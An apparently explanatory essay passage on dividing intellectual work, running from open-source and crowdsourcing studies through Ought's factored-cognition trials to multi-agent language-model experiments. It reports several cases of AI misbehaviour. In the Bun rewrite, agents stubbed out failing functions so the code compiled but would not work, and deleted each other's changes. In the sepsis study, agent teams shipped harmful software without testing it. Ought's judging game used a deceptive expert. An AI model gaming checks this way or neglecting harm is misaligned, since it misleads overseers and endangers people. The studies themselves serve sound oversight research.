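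Mockus, Fielding and Herbsleb (2002), in *Two case studies of open source software development*, then tested their ideas on Mozilla, a web browser that began as a commercial product. Mozilla was much larger than Apache and used more of an ordinary company's methods, including named owners who had to approve changes to their modules. This agrees with a prediction from the first study, that a project too big for one close-knit core would need stricter boundaries between its parts. Mozilla's code had fewer faults than Apache's, but Apache's developers solved problems faster.

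### The projects that never grew

Two famous successes cannot show that a small core makes a project succeed. Crowston, Wei and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 116 projects on the hosting site SourceForge in *Core and periphery in Free/Libre and Open Source software team communications*. They identified the core in three ways, by who was on the official list of developers, who posted most of the messages about bugs, and who exchanged messages with whom. In every case the core was a small fraction of the contributors.

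Different methods of identifying a project's core group often picked different people. Gaim, an instant-messaging program, had 1,521 participants. Eleven were official developers, two had posted more than a third of the messages, and three formed the centre of the communication network. Only one person was in all three groups. A support manager can post many messages without deciding how the program works, so counting activity is an unreliable way to find the people who understand the whole program.

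SourceForge then hosted more than 50,000 projects, but only 140, about 0.3 per cent, met the study's minimum of more than seven developers and more than 100 fault reports. Many of the others were inactive or had only one programmer, so a small core did nearly all the work in those too. If work is as concentrated in failed projects as in successful ones, concentration does not explain success. A fair comparison would need failed projects that had tried to divide similar work among similar numbers of people, and these tend to leave few records.

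### Does a program copy its makers?

In 1968 the programmer Melvin Conway argued that an organisation can only produce designs that copy its own communication structure. He described a research organisation that assigned five people to write a compiler for one programming language and three to write a compiler for another. (A compiler translates a program into instructions a computer can carry out.) The first compiler ran in five stages and the second in three. People now call Conway's argument Conway's law, and researchers call a testable version of it the mirroring hypothesis.

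MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, tested the hypothesis on pairs of programs that do the same job. In each pair, one program came from a company, where a small team typically works full-time in one place, and the other from a scattered open-source community. If the hypothesis is right, the scattered group should write more modular code, with fewer dependencies between parts. The researchers used software to list the dependencies within each program and calculated how far a change to one part could spread.

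This measure is sensitive enough that a single careless link between files can undo much of the benefit of a near-decomposable design. Suppose a program has six files in two groups of three, and each file depends on the other two in its group. A change to any file can then affect half of the program, counting the file itself. If a programmer makes one file in the first group use one file in the second, a change anywhere in the second group can reach all six files. Changes in the first group can still reach only three, so the average rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

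The open-source program was significantly more modular in every pair, and in the most extreme case a change could spread about eight times as far in the company's version. Scattered volunteers may write modular code because they seldom talk. But the cause could also run the other way, since a less modular program may never attract volunteers. MacCormack and colleagues note that some people, including Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, consider modularity a requirement for this way of working.

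Mozilla's history offers some support for that second view. In an earlier study, MacCormack, John Rusnak and Carliss Baldwin found that Mozilla's code was much less modular than Linux's when Netscape made it public in 1998. Programmers then deliberately redesigned it so that outsiders could contribute, and within months it was more modular than Linux. To do this, they first had to understand the original code.

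Other research has followed single projects inside companies. In one, cited by MacCormack and colleagues, programmers finished tasks faster when those whose parts depended on each other talked to each other. In another, on a jet engine, teams whose parts connected usually communicated, but they were more likely to neglect a connection that crossed an organisational boundary. Such habits cause problems when a product needs to be divided differently. Leading makers of photolithography machines, which print circuits on computer chips, repeatedly lost their position when a new generation of machines fitted the components together differently.

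If Conway was right, isolated workers organized as a tree will tend to produce answers with the same structure. Whoever divides the question at the top decides which ideas can be considered together, and a connection between two branches will be missing from the answer unless someone above them thinks to look for it.

But the hypothesis has many exceptions. Colfer and Baldwin (2010), in *The Mirroring Hypothesis*, reviewed 102 studies and found support in 69 per cent of cases. Support was strongest within single firms, weaker across firms and weakest in open collaborative projects. The published 2016 version covers 142 studies and again describes mirroring as common in firms and industries but not universal. It adds that in industries where technology changes quickly, firms probably do better if they also know about parts they don't make.

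Colfer and Baldwin say that open projects replace lines of communication that match the design's dependencies with "actionable transparency", meaning that everyone can see the current design and has the means to change it. An Apache developer could alter a file without ever having written to its main author, because they could read the code, test the change on their own server and learn from the objections of anyone who had seen the email about it. Developers needed little conversation because they had access to nearly everything, whereas a context limit restricts how much a worker can see.

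### Delay when work crosses sites

In 2003 James Herbsleb and Audris Mockus reported a study of software development at the telecommunications company Lucent. Changes that involved people at more than one site took about two and a half times as long as similar changes made at a single site.

Changes that crossed sites involved more people than comparable local ones, and the number of people strongly predicted the delay, so distance did not appear to cause the delay directly. In a survey, staff who thought distant colleagues would help out when the workload was heavy also tended to report less delay. The comparison was not an experiment, and a change may need both more people and more sites because it is harder in ways the records don't capture.

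The result suggests that managers should be careful about how they divide work. If a change needs knowledge from two places, someone at each has to take part, and each may have to wait for the other. A factored system can reduce the waiting, because a fast AI worker answers at once. It can't reduce the number of people or agents who hold part of the answer unless the organiser divides the work differently.

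### When contributions become cheap

Both kinds of project have lasted. The English Wikipedia passed seven million articles in 2025, and volunteers still maintain many of the programs that these researchers studied. But both tacitly depended on plausible contributions taking about as much effort to write as to check, and language models have made them easier to write than to check.

One of the 116 SourceForge projects was curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. It later began paying people who reported security faults. In July 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that about a fifth of that year's reports were worthless text from AI systems and that only about 5 per cent of all reports described a real vulnerability. Three or four members of the seven-person security team each spent between half an hour and several hours on every report. With three people spending half an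 hour each, a report takes at least 1.5 hours of work, so if one in 20 is real, the team spends at least 30 hours for every vulnerability it confirms. In January 2026 the project announced that it would stop paying for reports.

The problem lay more in how people used AI tools than in the tools themselves. In the autumn of 2025, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of possible faults that he had found with AI tools. The developers fixed dozens of them, and Stenberg praised Rogers's work. A report saves the core developers time if someone has already checked it against the code; otherwise they have to do all the checking themselves.

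In August 2025, Wikipedia's editors agreed that administrators could delete a page without the usual week of discussion if it showed clear signs that a language model had written it and nobody had reviewed it. The signs include references to publications that do not exist and sentences addressed to the person who asked for the text. Invented references are slow to check because a reviewer has to search for each one before concluding that it does not exist. The rule reduces this work by letting an administrator judge the whole page from a few obvious signs.

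The need to filter contributions is old: Apache's volunteers discarded most of the reports they received. Filtering worked because contributors chose their own tasks. People usually reported faults they had run into and repaired parts they understood, and all of them could read the whole program before writing anything. In a factored system, the organiser chooses the task, and a worker who does not understand it still has to return an answer. Someone must then judge that answer, and in the projects that lasted, the few people who understood how the whole project fitted together made such judgments.

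## Trials with people who see only one piece of the work

Wikipedia editors can read a whole article before changing it, but people who do small paid jobs online usually see much less of the work. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for these jobs, employers mostly post tasks that take seconds or minutes and pay a few cents, such as labelling a photograph. Around 2010 researchers began combining these small jobs to do harder work, and in 2018 Ought started trials to explore the factored cognition hypothesis itself.

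### Editing by strangers

In *Soylent* (2010), Bernstein, Little and colleagues describe an addition to Microsoft Word that sends paragraphs to Mechanical Turk workers for shortening or proofreading. They found that roughly 30 per cent of the results of such open-ended jobs were poor. Some workers did as little as possible. One, asked to proofread a paragraph full of errors, added a single character. Others did too much, like the worker who replaced one adjective with ten synonyms in a row.

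Soylent splits the job of shortening a paragraph into three steps. Up to ten people first mark passages they think could be shorter, and the program keeps any that at least a fifth of them mark. Up to five others then rewrite each passage, and up to five more vote to remove bad rewrites. Different people find and fix the passages because a lazy worker who did both would choose the easiest one.

In tests on five texts, workers cut the length to between 78 and 90 per cent of the original, at an average cost of $1.41 per paragraph. In a separate proofreading test, workers caught 33 of 49 errors and corrected 29 of them, while Word's grammar checker caught 15.

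Of 126 suggested cuts, 37 were ungrammatical. Voters removed 19 of these but also rejected 15 good suggestions, so the ungrammatical share fell only from 29 to about 20 per cent.

Workers who rewrote a passage could see the whole paragraph, which gave them more context than a fully factored system would, but they could not see each other's changes. In one technical sentence, two workers made cuts that did not match. A similar mismatch would result from shortening "the first eight digits (the account number) and the last four (the branch code)" to "the first eight digits and the branch code". Each cut makes sense alone, but together they leave the reader with a description of one item and the name of the other.

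### An article made from single facts

In 2011 Aniket Kittur and three colleagues introduced CrowdForge, a system in which workers decide how to divide a job as well as doing the pieces. To produce an article about New York City, one worker wrote an outline. Others each looked up one fact for a heading in the outline, and another worker turned the facts under each heading into a paragraph. CrowdForge then put the paragraphs one after another.

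Five articles made this way took an average of 36 small jobs and cost $3.26 each. For comparison, the researchers paid eight people $3.05 each to write a whole article alone. Other workers rated the group articles at 4.01 out of 5 on average and the individual ones at 3.75. The Simple English Wikipedia article on the city scored 3.95.

This is a success for divided work, but the comparison controlled for budget and not for effort. Someone offered three dollars for a whole article has little reason to spend much time on it, and the individual articles averaged 393 words, against 658 for the groups. A city guide is also unusually easy to divide, since a paragraph about the subway doesn't have to agree with one about museums.

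One of the five outlines was bad, and it made everything that followed worse. In a further test, workers each combined three outlines, and raters preferred the results to the originals 61 per cent of the time.

The researchers then tried turning a scientific paper into a newspaper article. They worked with two journalists on a plan with 31 subtasks and had to revise parts of it several times. A professional journalist was impressed by how many of the opening paragraphs captured the main point. But none of the openings or descriptions of the research mentioned the important finding that it was hard to predict which songs would become popular. The paper's author remarked that many real reporters had missed it too.

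In both cases, people other than the workers had supplied the overall plan. In Turkomatic, another system from this period, the crowd also planned the work. 1cademy's *Crowdsourcing Workflows*, a page of study notes, reports that unsupervised workers had trouble planning. They did better when they knew more or when the requester could correct the plan along the way.

### One large task or many small ones

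These systems changed several things at once, including who did the work and how many people checked it. In 2015 Cheng, Teevan and colleagues, in *Break It Down*, isolated the effect of dividing a task by having the same person do all the pieces. Each of 110 people did one type of task:

| Task | Large version | Small version |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Add up ten prices on a receipt | Add one price at a time to a running total |
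| Sorting | Put seven lines of numbers in order | Compare two lines at a time |
| Transcription | Write down 30 seconds of speech | Write down five short clips |

Everyone did the work both as a large task and as small tasks, with and without interruptions. People made fewer errors with the small tasks, and 77 per cent preferred them, but the work took longer overall. Transcription did not take longer, probably because people doing the large version already stopped and started the recording as they went.

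The interruptions were short sums that appeared about every ten seconds. They seemed to slow people down on the large tasks but not on the small ones, as one would expect from Simon's story of the two watchmakers. The evidence for this difference was weak, however, because a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

Part of the benefit may come from the notes that small tasks force people to make. Someone who types a running total after each price no longer has to remember it. That is encouraging for factored cognition. But nobody in this experiment had to understand another person's notes, and Cheng and colleagues chose tasks they already knew how to divide.

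### Experts who follow a plan

Many jobs need skills that most Mechanical Turk workers do not have. For *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* (2014), Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues hired designers, researchers and programmers from an online marketplace and gave them a fixed sequence of steps. One person drew a rough design, another criticised it, and a programmer built a version for testing. Each step specified what the worker would receive and hand over.

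The researchers compared three such teams with three that organised themselves. All six had to build a mobile website for planning parties, using the same chat and shared folder. The teams with a plan took 13 hours of work on average, compared with almost 24 for the others. Members of the self-managed teams invented work while waiting for colleagues. Some teams did the steps in an unhelpful order, such as testing the rough design with users but never the finished software.

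Every planned team used less working time than every self-managed team. This would happen by chance one time in 20, since there are 20 ways to split six teams into two groups of three, and no result from an experiment this small could be stronger on that test. However, a self-managed team had the shortest elapsed time, because its members put in more hours at the same time.

The plan followed a well-known design process, and everyone could see the whole timeline and talk to the others. The experiment therefore supports the specialist claim. It also suggests that giving people a good division of the work is better than letting them find their own, at least when someone already knows the right steps.

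Some of the same researchers later argued, in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein, 2018), that fixed workflows constrain complex work. *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting* (1cademy, 2021) argues that people may see a better approach but be unable to adopt it because the plan already fixes the next step. A fixed plan also encourages them to think about their own step rather than the final product. 1cademy (2021) adds that one person's bad decision or departure can hold up everyone further along. Teams with defined roles but no fixed sequence could talk to one another and change course.

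Suppose a programmer discovers that a party website needs a feature the designer has left out. A team can discuss it and change the design, but someone working through a fixed sequence may have to build the wrong thing. Ought's trees avoid part of this problem because each worker decides how to divide the question they receive. But a worker who realises that the question is wrong can't change it, unless the person who asked it notices the mistake from the answer.

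### Ten minutes each

From September to November 2018, Ought ran an experiment in which people programmed in relay. Ben Goldhaber led it, and 103 programmers volunteered. The first player received a problem from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. After ten minutes, a new player who had not seen the earlier work took over the code and a shared document of notes. The relay ended when someone found the right answer, which the website could check.

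Each problem would have taken one player 20 to 90 minutes alone. The volunteers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours in total and solved four. They averaged 72 minutes per problem, which means many relays stopped before they had used as much time as a single person might need. Only 25 problems had at least five turns.

Some relays came close to the right answer. On one problem, 13 attempts produced an answer that was off by about 0.00000001. The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours trying to count "pandigital step numbers", which contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighbouring digits always differ by one. The program kept a list of which digits a number had used, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as unused. Nobody found the mistake, and it probably contributed to the chain's failure.

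A small test might have exposed the fault. Only one ten-digit number qualifies, 9876543210, and its 9 appears only at the start, so the faulty program would miss it and report that there were none. But a player needed time to understand the problem and the code before thinking of such a test. Forty-one people with ten minutes each had far more time in total than one person with an hour, but none of them had long enough to follow the program from beginning to end.

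### The cost of reading in

The time limit is harsher than it looks because every player has to read the problem again. Suppose a problem needs 60 minutes of work after someone has understood it:

| Minutes to read in | Useful minutes per turn | One person working alone | Relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 61 minutes | 7 players, 67 minutes |
| 4 | 6 | 64 minutes | 10 players, 100 minutes |
| 9 | 1 | 69 minutes | 60 players, 600 minutes |
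| 10 | 0 | 70 minutes | Never finishes |

Going from four minutes of reading to ten adds only six minutes for a person working alone, but it makes the relay impossible.

Notes can cause the same failure even if the problem is short. If each player has ten minutes, the problem takes four minutes to read, and each player adds notes that take another half a minute to read, then the first player has six minutes to work, the second has five and a half, and the thirteenth has none. Together they work for 39 minutes, so they never finish a job that needs 60. One player later recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes to read the problem and what others had tried.

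Anything that reduced the reading helped. Players started marking their notes with square brackets and crossing out text so that others could see what to skip. Some spent their turn tidying the document. The player who complained about the long document made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step. For one problem about prime numbers, that step was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a programmer can do in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Ought also found it useful when players wrote checks for parts of the code and kept a list of tasks that were ready to start.

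The prime test is a self-contained subtask, but a player who understood the larger problem had to recognize that it needed a prime test. The relay also let everyone read the full problem and all the notes, so it tested the effect of limiting the time each player had to build up context, without requiring anyone to work on an isolated piece.

### Why the relay results are hard to interpret

Ought did not rigorously compare the relays with people working alone. It concluded only that inexperienced players were probably less efficient in a relay on this kind of problem. At least three explanations for the failures have little to do with whether thought can be divided.

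Inexperience may well explain the results. Ought found that people usually needed several attempts before they learned to help the next player instead of trying to get as far as possible themselves. An interim count lists 98 users and 281 attempts, an average of fewer than three per person. A small number of people did much of the work, so most players probably stopped before they had learned to do the task well.

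Project Euler problems often depend on a mathematical insight, and some of the volunteers could not have solved them alone in any amount of time. A relay might therefore have failed only because nobody in it was good enough at mathematics. The tools may also have contributed to failures, since a shared document can grow without limit and doesn't force players to summarise.

Practice and better software could reduce the time spent reading, so neither the relay's low success rate nor the 41-player chain is strong evidence against the factored claim. But they could not help with a problem that takes ten minutes to read even in its shortest form. Someone with more time would have to divide that problem first. A fairer test would let everyone practise, then give some problems to relays and others to the same people working alone.

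### Trees of questions

Mosaic, Ought's other system, was closer to the thought experiment. A participant saw one question in a tree and could answer it or ask subquestions, which went to other people. In late 2018 Ought ran seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. They mostly worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, and usually had 90 seconds for each piece.

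A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours in Mosaic, so participants finished only a few. Ought thought they could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice, but also that the trials had probably not reached the hardest part of factored cognition. Ought's head, Andreas Stuhlmüller, acknowledged that its early trials used people who already knew the research background.

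Ought tried two remedies. It limited how many characters people could read and write instead of rushing them. It also had people with full background knowledge answer the subquestions that seemed easiest to divide. This made the trees smaller, but the result then depended on Ought being right about which subquestions were easy to divide.

By 2019 Ought had stopped asking people to produce answers in this way, partly because any interesting task required an enormous tree, and was asking them to judge answers instead. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a game in which two experts, one honest and one trying to deceive, read a music review and gave competing answers to a question about it. A judge who could not read the whole review had to pick the honest answer by asking up to six questions, and other judges decided which replies to believe.

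The trees of subquestions still grew too large. One ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, without reaching an answer. Ought had hoped that players would discover good strategies by trying to win, but most of their ideas applied only to this game. Ought concluded that a few people would have to work on strategies full-time, and that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

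### Judging one step of an argument

Ought (2020) reduced the trees to one or two layers so that trials would finish. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with short quotations, or with smaller claims backed by their own quotations. A second expert added quotations against each step. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to be right. The system accepted a claim only if every step passed.

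| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| One layer of evidence | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Two layers, one step per judge | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The system rarely accepted a false claim but rejected more than half of the true ones. That is a reasonable tradeoff if a false answer is dangerous. The second layer made no clear difference.

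These modest figures are probably too favourable. Ought chose the rules for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the results, and three other versions of the rules gave two-layer accuracies of 67, 59 and 55 per cent. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. Ought's staff, who knew the purpose of the trial, wrote the claims and chose ones that suited a two-layer argument.

One of the mistakes shows how a judge can be misled without reasoning badly. One expert falsely claimed that a film was about high-school activists, and supported the claim with quotations in which the critic called the characters "kids" and "brats". The critic meant that they were immature adults, but the remarks that made this clear were scattered through the review, and the second expert had only 200 characters for a rebuttal. Ought suggested letting experts explain their rebuttals in their own words, which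 might help, but the judge would then have to trust the summary of someone who had read the whole review.

Ought planned to try deeper trees and longer texts. But the next entries in its list of work on factored cognition, from September 2022, are a software library and a tutorial for writing programs that combine many small pieces of work by language models.

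## Trials with teams of language-model agents

Most of the volunteers in Ought's relay experiment probably left before they learned to do the job well. With language models, a researcher can start a thousand identical workers in an afternoon, choose every word each one reads, and erase their memories between tasks. The researcher can also repeat the trial with one thing changed, such as whether the workers may write to one another.

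This control keeps information about the larger task out of a fresh copy's context, but it doesn't remove what the model learned in training, which may include a standard way of solving that very problem.

### One agent against a team on the same budget

A team of five agents may beat a single agent only because it does five times as much thinking. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) removed this advantage by giving single agents and teams the same instructions, tools and total budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt. (Tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write.) The study tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5 families, but only eight of them on the last two tasks below.

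Two of their four team designs resemble factored work. In one, agents worked in isolation and a program joined their answers together. In the other, a coordinator gave out tasks and collected the results, and the other agents could not write to each other. These are the average success rates:

| Task | One agent | Isolated agents | Agents with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
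| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Finding facts on the web | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line work | 34% | 35% | 28% |

Financial analysis divides well among agents. One agent could study regulation and news, another the company's official filings and a third its operations, before the coordinator combined their findings. In Minecraft, making a wall means looking up the recipe, placing six blocks and pressing a button. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory (which everyone could already see) to another, and the actual work to a third. Kim and colleagues rated the two tasks as almost equally complex, at 0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, so complexity does not explain why coordinated teams nearly doubled the success rate in financial analysis and halved it in Minecraft.

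The fixed budget explains part of the damage. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average and a coordinated team took 27.7, so the team had about 170 tokens for each turn instead of 670. The budget is fair for testing whether dividing the work is efficient, but Christiano and colleagues allow a group of copies to waste almost any amount of effort, so this is a harsh test of their claim. Nothing in the trial compared the isolated agents' answers with each other, so their poor results are little evidence about voting.

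Kim and colleagues found that using a team tended to stop improving results once a single agent could succeed more than about 45 per cent of the time. This threshold is only a rough guide. Coordinated teams did worse than single agents at command-line work, even though single agents succeeded there well under 45 per cent of the time. The term behind the threshold is also no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for the data coming from only six sets of tasks.

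On the web task, strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than weak workers under a strong one in all three model families. This goes against a pattern that began with de Prony, in which dividing the work is the hardest part. Perhaps searching the web is easy to divide but hard to carry out.

Adding agents also adds the kind of overhead that Brooks described. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications each used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams. Token counts don't show whether a larger team would have built a better application.

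### A million moves without a mistake

The 20-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). Reasoning models working alone usually manage five or six disks, and beyond that their success rate falls to zero. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, from November 2025, copies of a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, each made a single move. Each agent received instructions containing the current arrangement of the disks, the previous move and a strategy that works for any even number of disks. It wrote down the next move and the resulting arrangement, which a program passed to the next agent.

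Several copies answered the same question until one answer led every other by three votes. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, errors are independent and all wrong answers to a question agree, requiring a two-vote lead would result in about one wrong move in a million, or roughly one in the whole game. Requiring a three-vote lead would result in about one in a billion.

Errors were not fully independent, because the model repeatedly made mistakes on some positions. One move needed 18 rounds of voting. The program therefore discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. About one in ten answers of more than 700 tokens was wrong, and discarding answers like these meant that the first two votes on a move were less often both wrong.

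The experiment tests whether agents can reliably carry out a known method, and the researchers describe it that way. They took the strategy the models usually suggested and put it in every prompt. The puzzle also suits handovers unusually well because, unlike the players in Ought's relays, the next agent does not need to know what came before.

The paper asks whether there are important problems that nobody can divide into such small steps, or whose division would take too much computation to find. In a preliminary trial, agents voted on how to split up the multiplication of large numbers as well as on the answers. The results were promising, but multiplication is another problem that people already know how to divide.

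### Models that cut up a text for themselves

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model choose how to split a long text. They keep the text outside the model's context, and the model writes short programs to look at parts of it, cut it up and call copies of itself on the pieces.

In December 2025, this method let GPT-5 handle texts more than ten times as long as the model could read at once. Across four kinds of long-text task, its median advantage was 26 per cent over compaction, in which a model shortens what it has read to make room for more, and 130 per cent over a program-writing agent that could also call a model. Costs were comparable. Because that agent could delegate too, delegation can't explain the whole gain, and keeping the text outside the context probably helped. Training on the method improved a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by a median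 of 28 per cent.

These results are among the better evidence for the factored claim, because nobody planned the division in advance and each copy could work from a small piece. But the copy at the top has the question and can reopen any passage if an answer looks odd, which Ought's judges could not do. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (September 2026) describes a stricter arrangement where each call receives only its own subproblem and returns only the answer, so the call above it has no working to check.

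### Hierarchies designed by people and by models

Choosing how to divide the work gets harder when agents have different abilities and must act in a certain order. Ji, Hyun and Chen tested this in September 2026 on 25 simulated wildfire missions with up to 50 agents (*Organizational principles enable collective intelligence in embodied AI*, 2026). For example, drones can scout but not fight fires, and helicopters can carry firefighters.

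Their hierarchies had two types of manager. One type assigned work that agents could do at the same time, such as searching different areas. The other divided work into phases, such as finding the fire with a drone before sending a crew. Either type could supervise managers of the other type. In the largest mission, a phase manager directed five group managers, who led 25 firefighters, 10 drones, 10 helicopters and 5 bulldozers.

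The researchers ran each design 1,000 times, divided equally among eight models, including ChatGPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemma-4:

| Who designed the hierarchy | Missions that succeeded | Failures mainly due to badly assigned tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A human expert | 53% | 8% of runs |
| A model, with a second model criticising its design | 42% | 21% of runs |
| A model alone | 35% | 30% of runs |

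Four earlier team designs succeeded in only 7 to 14 per cent of runs. Without a critic, models tended to add managers and layers that the mission didn't need. This agrees with the prediction that workers do much better when given a good division of the work than when they have to find one. However, DeepSeek-V4-Pro classified the failures, so the last column depends on its judgement. Ji and colleagues also compared teams only with other teams, so their results cannot show whether a single model commanding every vehicle would have done as well. Unlike workers in a strict tree, the managers could revise the plan as reports came in, and the workers could object to an assignment before it became final.

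### When checking the whole is nobody's job

A team can complete every subtask and still produce something harmful. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2026 study of this with Claude models. Either a single agent or a team of one manager and eight programmers had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000.

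No program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500, so treating n of the 100 test patients gives an average cost of 500 + 35n dollars. The limit allows 14 treatments, but 28 patients had sepsis, so a program that stayed within the limit would miss at least half of them.

Single agents mostly favoured catching sepsis, while teams gave it less weight. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agent's did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview's gap was 3 points, while the other models' were between 12 and 17. A model's record on one task is therefore a poor guide to how safely a team of its copies will behave on another.

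Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data, to notice the harm and to try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. The evidence is not conclusive, because the model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. It did, however, have to quote evidence for each label. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

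The programmers could read all the shared files but had no reason to use what they could see, like the bearing takers who read out digits without thinking of them as directions. Asking agents to review each other's modules did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system and able to change any file. Even with both, Opus 4.6 fell about 8 points short on the news task.

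An organiser could instead make the final test a separate subtask, in which a worker runs the software on a given set of patients and lists the missed cases. The worker could do this without knowing how others built the software, but someone who understood its purpose would have to think to ask for the test.

### Sixty-four copies rewrite a program

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, consisted of 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of a pre-release Claude Fable 5 translated it into Rust in 11 days in May 2026, with as many as 64 working at once. Jarred Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun. As an outside check, Willison (2026) searched a released Anthropic product that runs on Bun and found the names of 563 Rust files in it.

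Sumner first spent three hours agreeing with Claude on a guide to translating common patterns, and tried it on three files. The old program supplied most of the pieces of work, since each of its 1,448 files was one job. After the agents had translated them all, the compiler listed about 16,000 errors, each with the location of the code to fix. The agents then worked on the failing tests, which came from an existing collection with more than a million individual checks.

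For each change, one agent wrote the code, at least two looked for faults in it, and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the author's reasoning. Checkers who know less can be more independent, as with de Prony's calculators. The reviewers caught, for instance, a case where the program would have released memory that another part of it was still using.

Dividing the work also caused problems. Within minutes, agents sharing a folder were setting aside or deleting each other's unfinished changes. When Sumner told them to get every part to compile, some replaced the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. Each part then compiled, but the program would not have worked. Sumner corrected the instructions and let the agents continue.

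The rewrite passed the full set of tests on every platform, but users and developers later found 19 new faults, all since fixed. One arose in a handover between agents, when an agent set a storage limit to a temporary value of 64 and left a clear comment that a later phase should supply the real value, which was 2,048 in the original. The change was not on any agent's task list, and no later agent made it, so large projects ran out of room.

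### What cheap reading changes

Reading used up much of the time that Ought's relay players had. Sumner's figures suggest that agents also have to read a lot to get up to speed. His agents read about 78 billion tokens and wrote 690 million, or 113 read for every one written. A person working at that ratio would write very little, but it was affordable for the agents because 72 billion of the tokens they read were text that the computers had already processed and stored. The job cost about $165,000 at list prices, and Sumner estimates that it would have taken three engineers who knew the program a year.

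Copying has also improved. Sixty-four agents can work from the same guide word for word, without mishearing a number or forgetting a page. But exact copying also spreads any mistake in the guide to all of them, and it doesn't help when no agent thinks to mention a fact, as happened with the teams on HiddenBench.

More capable agents can each take a larger piece of the work, so it needs less division and fewer handovers. GPT-4.1-mini received one move at a time, while Claude Fable 5 received a whole file. Dividing the work still saves time. If all 64 copies had been busy for the full 11 days, one copy would have needed almost two years to do as much.

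Greater ability doesn't make the result easier to supervise, which is why Christiano and colleagues wanted to divide questions. Sumner read much of the new code, but he had to judge a change of more than a million lines mainly by the tests and by whether the reviewing agents were catching real faults. He could do this because the old program already showed the right behaviour.
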